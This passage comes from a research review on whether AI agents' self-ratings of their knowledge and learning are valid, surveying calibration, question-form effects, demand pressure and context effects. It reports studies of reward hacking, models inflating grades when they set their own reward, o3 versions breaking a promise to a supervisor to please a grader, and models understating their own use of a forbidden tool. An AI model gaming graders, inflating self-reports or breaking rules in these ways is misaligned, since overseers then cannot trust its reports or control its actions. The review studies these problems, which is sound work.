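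To separate the quality of feedback from the ability to use it, Yin and colleagues gave three models complete and correct marks for 398 questions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.989 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.995, so both could assess themselves accurately from a reliable record. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.835, although simple counting would have given it a perfect score. When they reversed 30% of the marks at random, GPT-5.5 fell to 0.715 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.760.

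All 18 models scored a perfect 1.000 when the prompt supplied their actual accuracy in each subject and asked them to report it. An accurate self-assessment may therefore be copied from the context. Empirica shows agents their past calibration results, so their ratings could come to match the evidence through copying. A copied figure is still useful if it is correct, but it gives the user no information that the software didn't already have.

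A model can also score well without knowing its strengths and weaknesses. The researchers compared statistical methods for estimating accuracy from the feedback. For 14 of the 18 models, a single average applied to every subject scored higher than any of the four methods that estimated each subject separately. For GPT-5.5, the single average scored 0.800 and the others about 0.61. An agent with a good idea of its overall accuracy could do well on this measure without noticing that it had improved in one subject and not in another.

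The users were simulated and the questions were multiple-choice, so feedback from real colleagues might be more or less informative. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more experience alone will make agents rate themselves more accurately.

### Agents that do improve

Some claims of improvement would be true. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) gave agents repeated practice at board games and the dungeon game NetHack. The models' weights were fixed, but each agent could save tools, strategies and notes for later games. In chess, an agent played 16 practice games per round, studied the results and revised what it had saved. It also played 12 test games against opponents of the same difficulty as in practice and 12 against stronger ones, and could not use these games when revising its notes. Every game began with a fresh context.

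The table shows some of the results. The board-game scores are percentages, with a draw counting as half a win. Final chess scores are averages over the last five of 21 checkpoints. The NetHack figures are approximate average game points from early and late in the run.

| Agent | Game | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Chess | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Chess | 25.0% | 66.4% |
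| Claude Fable 5 | Go, small board | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hex | 40% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | NetHack | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | NetHack | 570 | 420 |

Each starting chess score is based on 12 games, so a single win changes it by about 8 points and the exact gains are uncertain. But the final averages cover 60 games each, and the increases are too large to dismiss as noise. The increases also come from games the agents had not studied.

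Several other agents barely changed or got worse despite having the same opportunities. GPT-5.6 Sol improved at chess and Hex but got worse at NetHack, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved at Hex but got worse at Go. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent, though Claude Fable 5 went from 0% to 50% against them in Go. An agent that reported progress after every round would be right in some of these games and wrong in others.

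The notes and tools an agent saves are weak evidence on their own that it has improved. Singh and colleagues used another model to check whether agents applied relevant notes and tools when choosing their moves. The agents that improved least had often saved something relevant but didn't use it. The better learners used their saved material more, but still made mistakes with it. Saved material can also hurt performance, as when Claude Opus 5 made large gains at Go, then lost much of its performance at the last checkpoint because of an error in a tool it had made.

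A high final score also does not necessarily mean that an agent learned efficiently. Across chess, Go and Hex, Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level, but GPT-5.6 Sol gained an estimated 298 percentage points per $1,000 spent on learning, compared with 57 for Claude Fable 5. These estimates depend on each company's prices and on a curve fitted to the scores.

The study shows that agents can make real gains, so a large reported gain isn't necessarily wrong. But it did not collect the agents' own estimates of their improvement, so it doesn't show whether those that improved could tell.

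### What a better score consists of

Even when a test shows a gain, it can be unclear what the agent learned and from where. In *AstronautBench*, the space exploration study from the first section, the agent's correct answers rose from 24 to 44, but the recordings of its play did not support all of them. Yu and Tian checked this by having the agent cite the moments in the recordings where it had learned each answer.

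Supported answers rose more slowly than correct ones, from 18 to 26 according to one of the study's two AI judges and from 19 to 30 according to the other. The researchers' combined score adds a point for each correct answer with support, subtracts one for each correct answer without it, and scales the total to between −100 and 100. This score fell from 7.3 to 4.9 with the stricter judge and rose from 8.5 to 9.8 with the other, so whether the agent improved by this measure depends on which judge is used.

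The different measures also grew at different rates after the third round. The answer counts in the table come from the stricter judge.

| Measure | After round 3 | After round 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes | 618 | 1,046 | +69% |
| Places reached | 44 | 57 | +30% |
| Correct answers | 34 | 44 | +29% |
| Correct answers with support | 21 | 26 | +24% |
| Entries found in the rumour log | 9 | 9 | 0% |

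Saved notes grew more than twice as fast as correct answers. Empirica counts logged findings as evidence for an agent's "know" rating, so in a case like this the rating would overstate how many more questions the agent could answer.

A correct answer without support might come from the model's training, a guess, or something the agent saw but cited badly. The source hardly matters for a rating of current knowledge, but it matters a great deal for a claim that the agent learned the answer by doing the work.

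Of the 21 answers that became correct after the third round, 12 cited only evidence from earlier rounds, so the agent already had the relevant recordings before it answered correctly. It may have made better use of old material, or its answers may have varied between rounds, and it is hard to tell which from a single run.

A more controlled experiment shows that an agent can do better without new information. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) studied agents doing household tasks in a text-based world, such as finding an object and heating it. Before each step, the model wrote out what it predicted would follow each possible action, then rated the actions and took the one it rated highest.

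Writing predictions raised Qwen-27B's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3% over 134 games. That was about as good as seeing the actual result of each action in advance, which gave 88.8%. Yet two-thirds of the target objects the agent predicted it would find were not there. Replacing the predictions with reminders of what the agent had last seen in each place still produced 6.0 of the 9.0 percentage points of improvement.

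The text had to be relevant to the action, since attaching the predictions to the wrong actions lowered performance by 14.2 points. The benefit also appeared only over whole games. At single decisions, the three tested models' predictions changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.1 points, while seeing the actual results added 8.1 to 11.0. With the predictions, Qwen-27B returned less often to places it had already visited, which would be consistent with the predictions helping it keep track of what it knew.

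This is a real gain under the first section's definition of knowledge, because the agent does better with the text now in its context, even though it hasn't discovered anything. A log of findings could help an agent in the same way, by adding facts it already knew to its context when they are useful. The agent could then correctly report that it had learned nothing new even though its test score had gone up.

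## How the form of the question changes the rating

An agent can rate the same knowledge differently when the wording, scale or order of the questions changes. For a reported gain, the size of this effect matters less than whether it is the same before and after learning.

### How a language model produces a number

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on all the text in its context, including the question and the description of the scale. Asked for a rating from 0 to 9, it might assign 0.40 to "7", 0.45 to "8" and 0.15 to "9".

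The software then picks a token. At a temperature setting of 0, it always picks the most probable token, so the rating is 8. At higher temperatures, the choice is partly random, so the same question can also produce a 7 or a 9. A researcher who can see the probabilities can use them to calculate an average rating, which is 7.75 here.

A single answer can exaggerate a small change. If the probability of "7" rose to 0.46 and that of "8" fell to 0.39, the average would fall by only 0.06, but the rating at temperature 0 would drop from 8 to 7. Averaging repeated answers avoids this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that scores from 30 runs were almost identical to scores from the probabilities, with a correlation of 0.999, for the seven models whose probabilities were available.

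Models also tend to give round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly. Dai and Wang also examined token probabilities in two of the models and found that multiples of five received over 92% of the probability on the leading tokens. They suggest that models do this because round numbers are common in training text, which is consistent with these results but hard to prove from them.

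An agent with this habit can't easily report a gain of 0.02, because its rating will either stay the same or change by 0.05 or more. Some of the ratings in Empirica's examples, such as 0.82, are more precise, but the second decimal place doesn't show that the agent can tell 0.82 from 0.80.

### Where inflated confidence comes from

Two research groups have studied models' internal activity to find out what determines their confidence ratings. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and recorded how the model's internal activity changed. They focused on cases where the replacement sharply lowered the model's confidence.

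In those cases, a small set of components accounted for most of the inflated confidence. Cutting less than 0.6% of the connections between components removed 74 to 79% of the preference for high numbers over low ones. The same components appeared across different sets of questions.

These components didn't respond specifically to whether an answer was true, and the model was confident in what it had said either way. One question asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician, and the model answered "architect". The researchers replaced wrong answers like this with the correct one, a plausible wrong one ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). On average, all three replacements lowered confidence by similar amounts.

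Other parts of the model do respond to correctness. In other cases the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten components that mattered most in those cases included none of the ten behind the inflated ratings. Weakening the inflating components reduced one model's calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11, but a standard statistical correction to the finished ratings did better in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report. The improvement in calibration is therefore not evidence that the models became better at recognising their mistakes.

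Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. Working mainly with the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, they found that the model evaluates an answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the evaluation and retrieves it when stating a rating. When they copied the stored activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The stored evaluation also contained information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

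Both accounts could be right, since a rating could combine a useful evaluation with a bias towards high numbers. But both experiments asked about single, short answers. An agent rating its knowledge of a codebase has no single answer to evaluate, and it may have to construct a rating from its context when asked.

### A question that changes the state it asks about

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested whether a rating describes the model as it was before the question. The study covered eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations on different topics, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user.

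The ratings covered four states related to mood or feeling: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each state, the researchers built a probe, a measure calculated from the model's internal activity. For focus, they had the model answer neutral questions while acting focused and then while acting distracted, and used the difference between the two patterns of activity.

After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9 and calculated the average rating by weighting each digit by its probability. They left the questions and ratings out of the continuing conversation so that earlier ratings could not influence later ones. They read the probe twice, first over the reply before the question and then just before the model gave its rating.

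Over the ten turns, average ratings rose for all four states, by 0.30 to 0.86 points, but probe scores rose only for impulsivity. They fell for wellbeing, interest and focus, by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. Someone who subtracted the first interest rating from the last would therefore conclude that the models had become more interested, even though the probe score for interest fell.

The ratings were more closely related to the probe after the question than before it. Before the question, the association was positive and statistically significant in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, where the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings. After the question, the association was positive and significant in 19 combinations, and the probe explained an average of 13.6% of the variation.

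Martorell and Bianchi measured the effect of the rating question itself by comparing the model's activity just before it gave a rating with its activity just before it answered the user's real next message. The rating question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of the previous reply, with no mention of feelings, shifted it by the same amount.

This shift varied, so it would not cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. Probe scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between the score after a rating question and the score at the next ordinary reply was only 0.12. A constant shift would have left the correlation unchanged, so the question must have moved some scores much more than others.

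The ratings weren't arbitrary, since a model's rating moved by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, depending on the state, when the researchers pushed its activity along a probe's direction. But a rating was most closely associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and ratings changed little when the question was about the user instead.

The probes passed two separate checks, but they may measure the feelings a model expresses in its text more than any lasting state. The second reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so part of the 13.6% may come from the probe detecting the number the model is about to give. Each state had only one wording, and the models ran in a compressed form that could affect both measures.

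The experiment tested feelings in fairly small models, not knowledge in frontier agents. Asking an agent to rate its knowledge probably wouldn't change its scores on graded tasks, but it might change the agent's internal impression of what it knows. Among the models tested, larger models' ratings tracked the earlier state no better, though the question shifted their probe scores slightly less.

### Repeatable ratings that may not be valid

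A rating is repeatable if asking the same question again produces the same answer, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Repeatability is easy to get from a language model because, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out, a temperature of 0 makes answers almost identical by design.

In the self-efficacy study by Jackson and colleagues, models rated ten statements, such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort", from 1 to 4. They did this in separate sessions, either without a task beforehand or after working on three maths problems, answering three questions about social situations or writing three summaries. When the researchers repeated each condition three times, 95% of the individual ratings were the same every time. The table gives total scores for five of the models, on a scale from 10 to 40.

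| Model | No task | After maths | After social questions | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |

All ten models got every maths and social question right, so ability on those tasks can't explain why Grok 4 rated itself 13 points above Gemini. The tasks were too easy to show whether the ratings could predict performance, because every model had the same score. Grok 4 missed important details in two of its three summaries without giving itself a lower score.

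The differences between conditions are more relevant to a reported gain. Qwen3-30B's score is 20 points higher after maths than with no task, while Qwen3-4B's is 10 points lower. Neither model is likely to have learned or forgotten that much by answering three questions.

In their written reasons, models with high scores tended to describe themselves confidently and in human terms, while those with low scores wrote about the constraints of being a software system. This suggests that a task may change whether a model thinks a statement about effort or coping applies to it. That would be closer to gamma change, where the respondent redefines the concept, than to a change in ability.

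The ratings' repeatability also depended on asking only once. When the researchers asked follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?", Gemma 3 27B lowered its post-summary score from 21 to 10. Most models changed their scores much less, and sessions with revisions ended 1.3 points lower on average.

Agreement between separate sessions is also weak evidence that ratings stay stable within one. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a standard symptom questionnaire. For 30% of the combinations of question and condition, the score was identical in all 50 separate runs. Yet in four of five models, scores rose during a neutral conversation of nine exchanges. An agent's before-and-after ratings usually come from the same session, so this kind of drift would appear as a gain or a loss.

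Self-ratings can also stay steady while behavior changes. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play characters over 18 turns. Between the sixth turn and the last, the models' average self-ratings rose by no more than 0.20 points. Observer ratings of the characters with the most intense traits fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character. If agents' ratings of their own knowledge were as steady, their reported gain would be close to zero even when their performance had clearly changed.

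### Changing the scale, the wording or the order

Dai and Wang varied the rating scale while the models' accuracy stayed almost the same. They measured the ratings' metacognitive efficiency, which is meant to show how much of the available information about correctness a rating captures. The ideal value is 1. Moving from a 0–100 to a 0–20 scale improved efficiency by 0.03 to 0.08 in all seven models tested and reduced calibration error by 0.02 to 0.04 in the six main ones.

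Raising the bottom of the scale did more damage. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The models kept giving numbers near the top instead of spreading their answers over the new range. If software converts both scales to a range from 0 to 1, an answer of 90 becomes 0.90 on the ordinary scale but 0.75 on the shorter one. Switching scales between ratings could therefore create an apparent gain or loss of 0.15 even if the model answers 90 both times.

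When the scale ran from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of answers fell well outside it, depending on the model. Reversing the labels, so that the lowest number meant certainty, slightly reduced GPT-5.2's efficiency.

The efficiency results need some caution because the published figures are inconsistent. Dai and Wang report an average AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini. But given how often they report that it gave a rating of 100, and how often it was right when it did, its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.65 on any of their three question sets. The finding that it prefers round numbers doesn't depend on this calculation.

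Wording can matter even when questions seem equivalent. Zhao and colleagues repeated their answer-replacement experiment with four versions of the confidence question. Replacing the answer changed the model's preference for high numbers about three times as much with "How certain are you that it is correct?" as with "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" The first wording may prompt the model to describe a feeling and the second to give an estimate, though the experiment did not test this.

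Rewording a questionnaire may change the average result less than it changes the results for individual items. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) estimated an effect on models' self-reports separately for each item in a questionnaire, then estimated it again. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.54 when the text was the same, 0.39 when it was paraphrased and about 0.30 between parallel versions of the questionnaire. The average effect stayed positive throughout. Some of the disagreement between estimates must be noise, because the correlation was only 0.54 even when the text was identical.

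A larger change of format can remove the agreement altogether. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* measured the same traits with direct statements and with short scenarios. Across models, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of −0.07, so a model's rank on a trait in one format generally did not predict its rank in the other.

Evidence on whether question order affects ratings is mixed. In the self-efficacy study, shuffling the statements left the total score unchanged in 39 of 40 combinations of model and task. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave models personality questionnaires in 250 different orders and found much more variation. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a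 scale from 1 to 5.

The difference may come from how the researchers presented the questions. Jackson and colleagues put all ten statements in one prompt. Tosato and colleagues asked one question at a time, and question order made a difference only when they kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. In a separate comparison using paraphrased questions, keeping this history made answers more variable in models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones.

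A standard deviation of 0.3 is 7.5% of the range of a 1–5 scale. If ratings on a 0–1 scale varied to the same degree, and the errors in two ratings were independent, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.11. This estimate is rough at best, because personality questions are vaguer than questions about a codebase. That much variation would still be enough to hide a real gain of 0.05 on a single task.

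The text before a rating also includes the model's own reasoning. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found that phrases such as "answer wait let" tended to accompany high confidence, measured mainly by the probability of the chosen answer. Telling a small model, Phi-4 mini, to avoid such phrases reduced its calibration error from 0.285 to 0.128. But telling it to use them reduced the error almost as much, to 0.132, so the phrases themselves may not have been the cause.

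### When a form effect cancels

The table shows how four kinds of form effect change a reported gain, assuming strictness and demand stay at zero and there is no other noise.

| Effect of the question | Knowledge | Self-rating | Real gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.10 both times | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Adds 0.10 before and 0.20 after | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
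| Squeezes ratings towards the top | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Rounds to the nearest 0.10 | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The effect of a question's wording cancels completely only if it adds the same amount to both ratings. Asking the identical question twice makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the agent reads the final question after a long stretch of work. Empirica explains the two ratings differently, which risks the error in the second row. The bug-finding prompt described earlier showed that this risk is not trivial.

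In the third row, the rating is 0.60 plus 0.40 times the agent's knowledge. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the 0.60, but the reported gain is still 40% of the real one. This would mislead a developer comparing two agents if one compressed its ratings more than the other. Rounding is less serious, since the errors should largely average out over many tasks with different starting levels.

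A form effect measured once may not be a reliable correction for later ratings. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested a similar correction on 12 models' preferences for answers such as "Yes" or "No". It worked well under the conditions where they had calculated it. When they moved it to a different prompt format, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 65 of 624 cases. Moving it to different questions of the same type succeeded in 22% of cases. The models chose between labels rather than giving ratings, but the results suggest that a form effect can change with both the prompt and the subject.

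In the same experiment, correcting the label preference raised the accuracy of one version of Llama 3.1 on a set of simple reading questions from 59% to 88%, without changing the model's knowledge. If a quiz used one answer format before the work and another after it, the change of format alone could therefore produce a large tested gain.

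## Pressure to report progress

People in experiments often guess what the researcher hopes to find, and some adjust their answers to fit. The psychologist Martin Orne described this problem in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962) and called the cues that reveal an experiment's purpose "demand characteristics". These cues cause demand effects, such as when people claim progress to please whoever ran their course.

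A language model's answers can shift in the same way, whether or not it wants approval. Developers train models partly by having people or programs score their outputs, then making high-scoring outputs more likely. If confident reports of success score higher, the model will produce more of them. A prompt that hints at the expected result can have a similar effect without further training, because the hint becomes part of the context for the model's answer.

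Researchers limit demand effects in human studies by blinding, which means hiding the experiment's purpose from participants. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) warns that blinding can backfire when a model plays the participants, because changing one detail of the prompt can also change what the model assumes about unstated details. Similarly, an agent asked to rate its knowledge without being told why might infer a reason.

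### Acting on what the grader rewards

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about what earns a high score. They trained two copies each of unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different points in its training, on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then did a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

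A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader. A grader can also score self-ratings, but this experiment measured actions in versions without safety training, so it doesn't show that released models inflate their self-ratings.

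The researchers used documents partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and followed the user's preference over the grader's. If an experimenter wrote "we expect your rating to rise" in a prompt and the rating stayed the same, the agent might still be sensitive to less obvious pressure.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

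In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do certain things and compared the answers with what the models did. They used nine tests and nine models, and ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most of the tests concern conduct, such as lying under pressure or breaking a company's rules, and only one concerns knowledge.

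Blandfort and Pawar tested how often a model gives up a correct exam answer when the user insists that another option is right. They measured this for each subject and separately asked the model how often it would give up its answer in 100 such situations. Llama 3.3 70B predicted zero for every subject. In other versions, they asked about "capable AI agents in general", showed the model the actual test items, or had it choose which of two situations would be more likely to produce the behaviour.

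| Question | Correlation with behaviour | Average bias (points) | Average size of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About itself | +0.04 | −19 | 25 |
| About AI agents in general | +0.16 | −7 | 27 |
| Choice between two situations | +0.22 | – | – |
| About itself, with test items | +0.24 | −9 | 23 |
| About AI agents in general, with test items | +0.28 | −2 | 24 |

The correlations measure how well the answers identified the situations in which a model was most likely to act in a given way. Models could barely identify these situations from a description, and they did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

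The bias is the predicted rate minus the measured rate, and it is negative because the models did these things more often than they predicted. On the six tests of harmful behaviour, the models' predictions about themselves were on average 15 points lower than their predictions about AI agents in general. The largest understatement, 42 points, was on a test that puts agents under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool.

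When models were asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves, much of the average bias disappeared because overestimates on some tests offset underestimates on others. The typical error was slightly larger. On one test, which offered a higher score for an answer the models believed was wrong, their predictions were only 2 points too low for themselves but 31 points too high for AI agents in general.

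Some of the results look like a demand effect. When the prompt for that test said that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction about itself fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. The added description made the behaviour sound worse, but it also gave the models more information, so the drops can't be attributed to pressure alone.

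Other results suggest that the models were responding to the question's wording or didn't know the answer. When models were asked about themselves, 72% of answers were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that "would you" prompts a statement of policy, such as "I would not", whereas the general question prompts an estimate. They also tried a survey method in which respondents report only how many behaviours on a list apply to them, without admitting to any particular one. This recovered no useful signal, which is evidence against the idea that the models knew the answer and were hiding it, though the study can't fully rule that out.

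The only test of knowledge asked models to predict their accuracy on exam questions in different subjects. Given only a description, they predicted accuracy 7 points higher for themselves than for AI agents in general, so they rated themselves more favorably here too. They still underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points, but overestimated it by 7 points when they saw the actual questions.

The models predicted accuracy 15 points higher when they could see the questions, although their measured accuracy was the same. A tool that used the prediction made without the questions as a baseline and the one made with them as a final rating would report a 15-point gain when nothing had improved. The models made the two predictions in separate prompts and in different formats, so the difference may be due more to seeing the questions and to the format than to pressure.

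A larger comparison of self-descriptions with behaviour also found little agreement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the questionnaire study from the previous section, had 151 people rate a selection of the models' responses to ordinary prompts. The average correlation between these ratings and the models' self-descriptions was 0.09. The paper suggests this may be because later stages of training teach models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making them behave that way, but it did not test this.

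### When a model's own grade is its reward

Pressure has a clearer effect when a model's grade for its own work determines its reward in training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In two of the conditions, the model answered and then graded itself from 0 to 1. Its reward was that grade in one condition and an outside score in the other.

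If an agent's reward is the grade it gives itself, reporting a grade of 1 always earns a reward of 1. An agent that honestly reports 0.70 receives 0.30 less in every round, and better work can't earn it more than falsely reporting 1 would.

Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average outside score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and 0.55 when training ignored it. With the self-grade as the reward, inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews, perhaps because a review has a clear right answer. In this respect, rating how well an agent understands a codebase is more like grading a summary.

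Higher grades explain only part of the difference for summaries. Llama's outside score was about 0.05 when it set its own reward, compared with about 0.20 in a third condition with an outside score and no self-grading. The outside score also measured word overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words could score badly. The 0.55 may therefore exaggerate the models' ordinary overconfidence. The comparison between the two self-grading conditions is more reliable because both used the same prompts and outside score.

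The inflation came from training, and Empirica doesn't train the agent it monitors. The result would apply directly if a developer later used such ratings to train a model. Rewarding the reported gain would encourage an agent to underrate itself before the work and overrate itself after it, since it could get the largest reward by rating itself 0 before and 1 after.

Scores can also inflate without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model repeatedly revised essays within a single context, using an evaluator's feedback. The evaluator's scores rose while human scores fell. An agent that keeps revising its work until a model approves it could therefore report progress where a person would see none.

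### A tool that promises relief

The closest experiment to telling an agent that it should have improved measured self-reported distress. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each tool call, the models rated how unpleasant their current state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

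The models could also call a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state" and clearing accumulated strain. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After a model used it, the next rating was 1.17 points lower on average, although no run succeeded. A neutral tool that reported the system's status had a smaller effect in all four models.

The description affected ratings more than the message did. When Szeider kept the description and made the message neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29 points. Telling the models to rate only the task's progress and treat the tool's language as cosmetic did not suppress the effect in two of the four models.

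Some of the drop may be a return to normal after a high rating, since the description told models to use the tool when they noticed strain. The neutral tool is an imperfect check on this because models used it less often and perhaps at different moments. But ratings were also lower across whole sessions when the relief tool was available, which a temporary peak would not explain.

Distress ratings may be more open to suggestion than knowledge ratings, which an agent can check against what it has read. If the finding also applies to knowledge ratings, a tool that returns the message "investigation complete" could raise the next "know" rating even when the investigation found nothing.

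### Questions that presume learning and ratings that unlock tools

Empirica's final question, "What did I learn?", and its readiness threshold could both create this kind of pressure. No published experiment seems to have tested whether either affects ratings of knowledge, so the case against them is inferred from the studies above.

The final question implies that the agent has learned something, so an agent that replies in words first will probably list gains before it chooses a number. The baseline question doesn't prompt such a list, so the pressure to report progress still affects the difference between the two numbers.

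The threshold applies at the readiness check but not at the baseline. Suppose an agent normally rates itself accurately, and its knowledge rises from 0.50 to 0.60 as it reads the code. If it answers 0.70 to unlock its tools, it reports a gain of 0.20 instead of 0.10.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the agent knows from a stated threshold when to keep investigating. An agent at 0.60 might read two more files and honestly reach 0.70, which is what the rule is meant to achieve.

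*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives this reply some support. Half of the tasks in the experiment were deliberately vague, such as "put a mug somewhere". Agents rated how incomplete each request was, from 0 to 1, and the prompt required them to ask for clarification at 0.5 or above. On household tasks, their F1 score was 36% higher than with a method that asked only for confidence in the next action. The F1 score combines how many vague requests the agents caught with how often their questions were justified. But the prompt also defined points on the scale and told agents to be meticulous, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributed.

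Matsnev also ran the agents with stated thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Across five models and two sets of tasks, the share of vague requests they asked about fell in 17 of the 20 steps to a higher threshold. The threshold would have made little difference if the agents had first decided whether to ask and then picked a rating to match. They therefore don't seem to have simply fitted their ratings to the rule, though they could have made smaller adjustments. The incentive was also different, because a high rating led to a question rather than permission to proceed.

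In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that an agent's doubts about its own reasoning can justify more checking or a delay, even when they shouldn't force it to abandon its conclusion. Agolli also warns that rewarding agreement between an agent's conclusions and its self-assessments may just train the agent to rate its conclusions favorably. The same could happen with Empirica's threshold if developers trained agents to pass it, so letting a higher self-rating end a delay is riskier than letting a low one start it.

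Researchers could distinguish pressure from useful investigation by telling a random half of the agents the threshold and giving all the agents the same scored test before they start editing. The figures below are invented and assume that agents who don't know the threshold average 0.60 on both the rating and the test.

| Effect of stating the threshold | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
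| Pressure only | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Useful investigation only | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The ratings are the same in every row, so only the test can distinguish between the explanations. A second version would give every agent the same finished investigation, then ask for a rating with or without the threshold in the prompt. Extra reading couldn't explain any difference in the average rating, but agents might still have taken 0.70 as the definition of "ready to start", which would be a change of standard rather than a response to pressure.

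## How earlier answers and gathered material change a rating

Text that builds up in an agent's context can change the agent's rating even when its knowledge stays the same. By the final rating, an agent has often read other people's code, run into problems and written down its own conclusions. It had none of that text in its context when it gave its baseline rating.

The response shift hypothesis is that some of this text changes the agent's internal standard. An agent with fixed weights doesn't carry a standard from one rating to the next, as a person might. For each rating, it works out from its training and context what a "know" of 0.80 requires. Apart from random variation, the standard can therefore change only if the context does, and deleting the new text should restore the old standard.

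In the login example from the first section, reading an expert's carefully written module might make the agent require more understanding before it gives a 0.80. Finding the timing fault in the session store could do the same, if the agent realises that understanding the login code isn't enough. The agent's own notes could also make it more lenient. If it wrote "I understand how login works here" after reading two files, it may later treat reading two files as enough for a high rating.

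No published study seems to have tested this directly, and no one seems to have given a language model a retrospective pretest. A direct test would have an agent rate its own knowledge before and after work and check separately whether its rating standard had changed, for example by having it rate the same descriptions of other agents both times.

Two other effects of context could easily look like a changed standard. The agent may anchor on its first rating, keeping the second close to it. It may also mistake the amount of material it has gathered for knowledge. In the table, the agent's knowledge always rises from 0.50 to 0.70, and its first rating is always 0.50.

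| What happens by the final rating | Final rating | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing distorts the rating | 0.70 | 0.20 |
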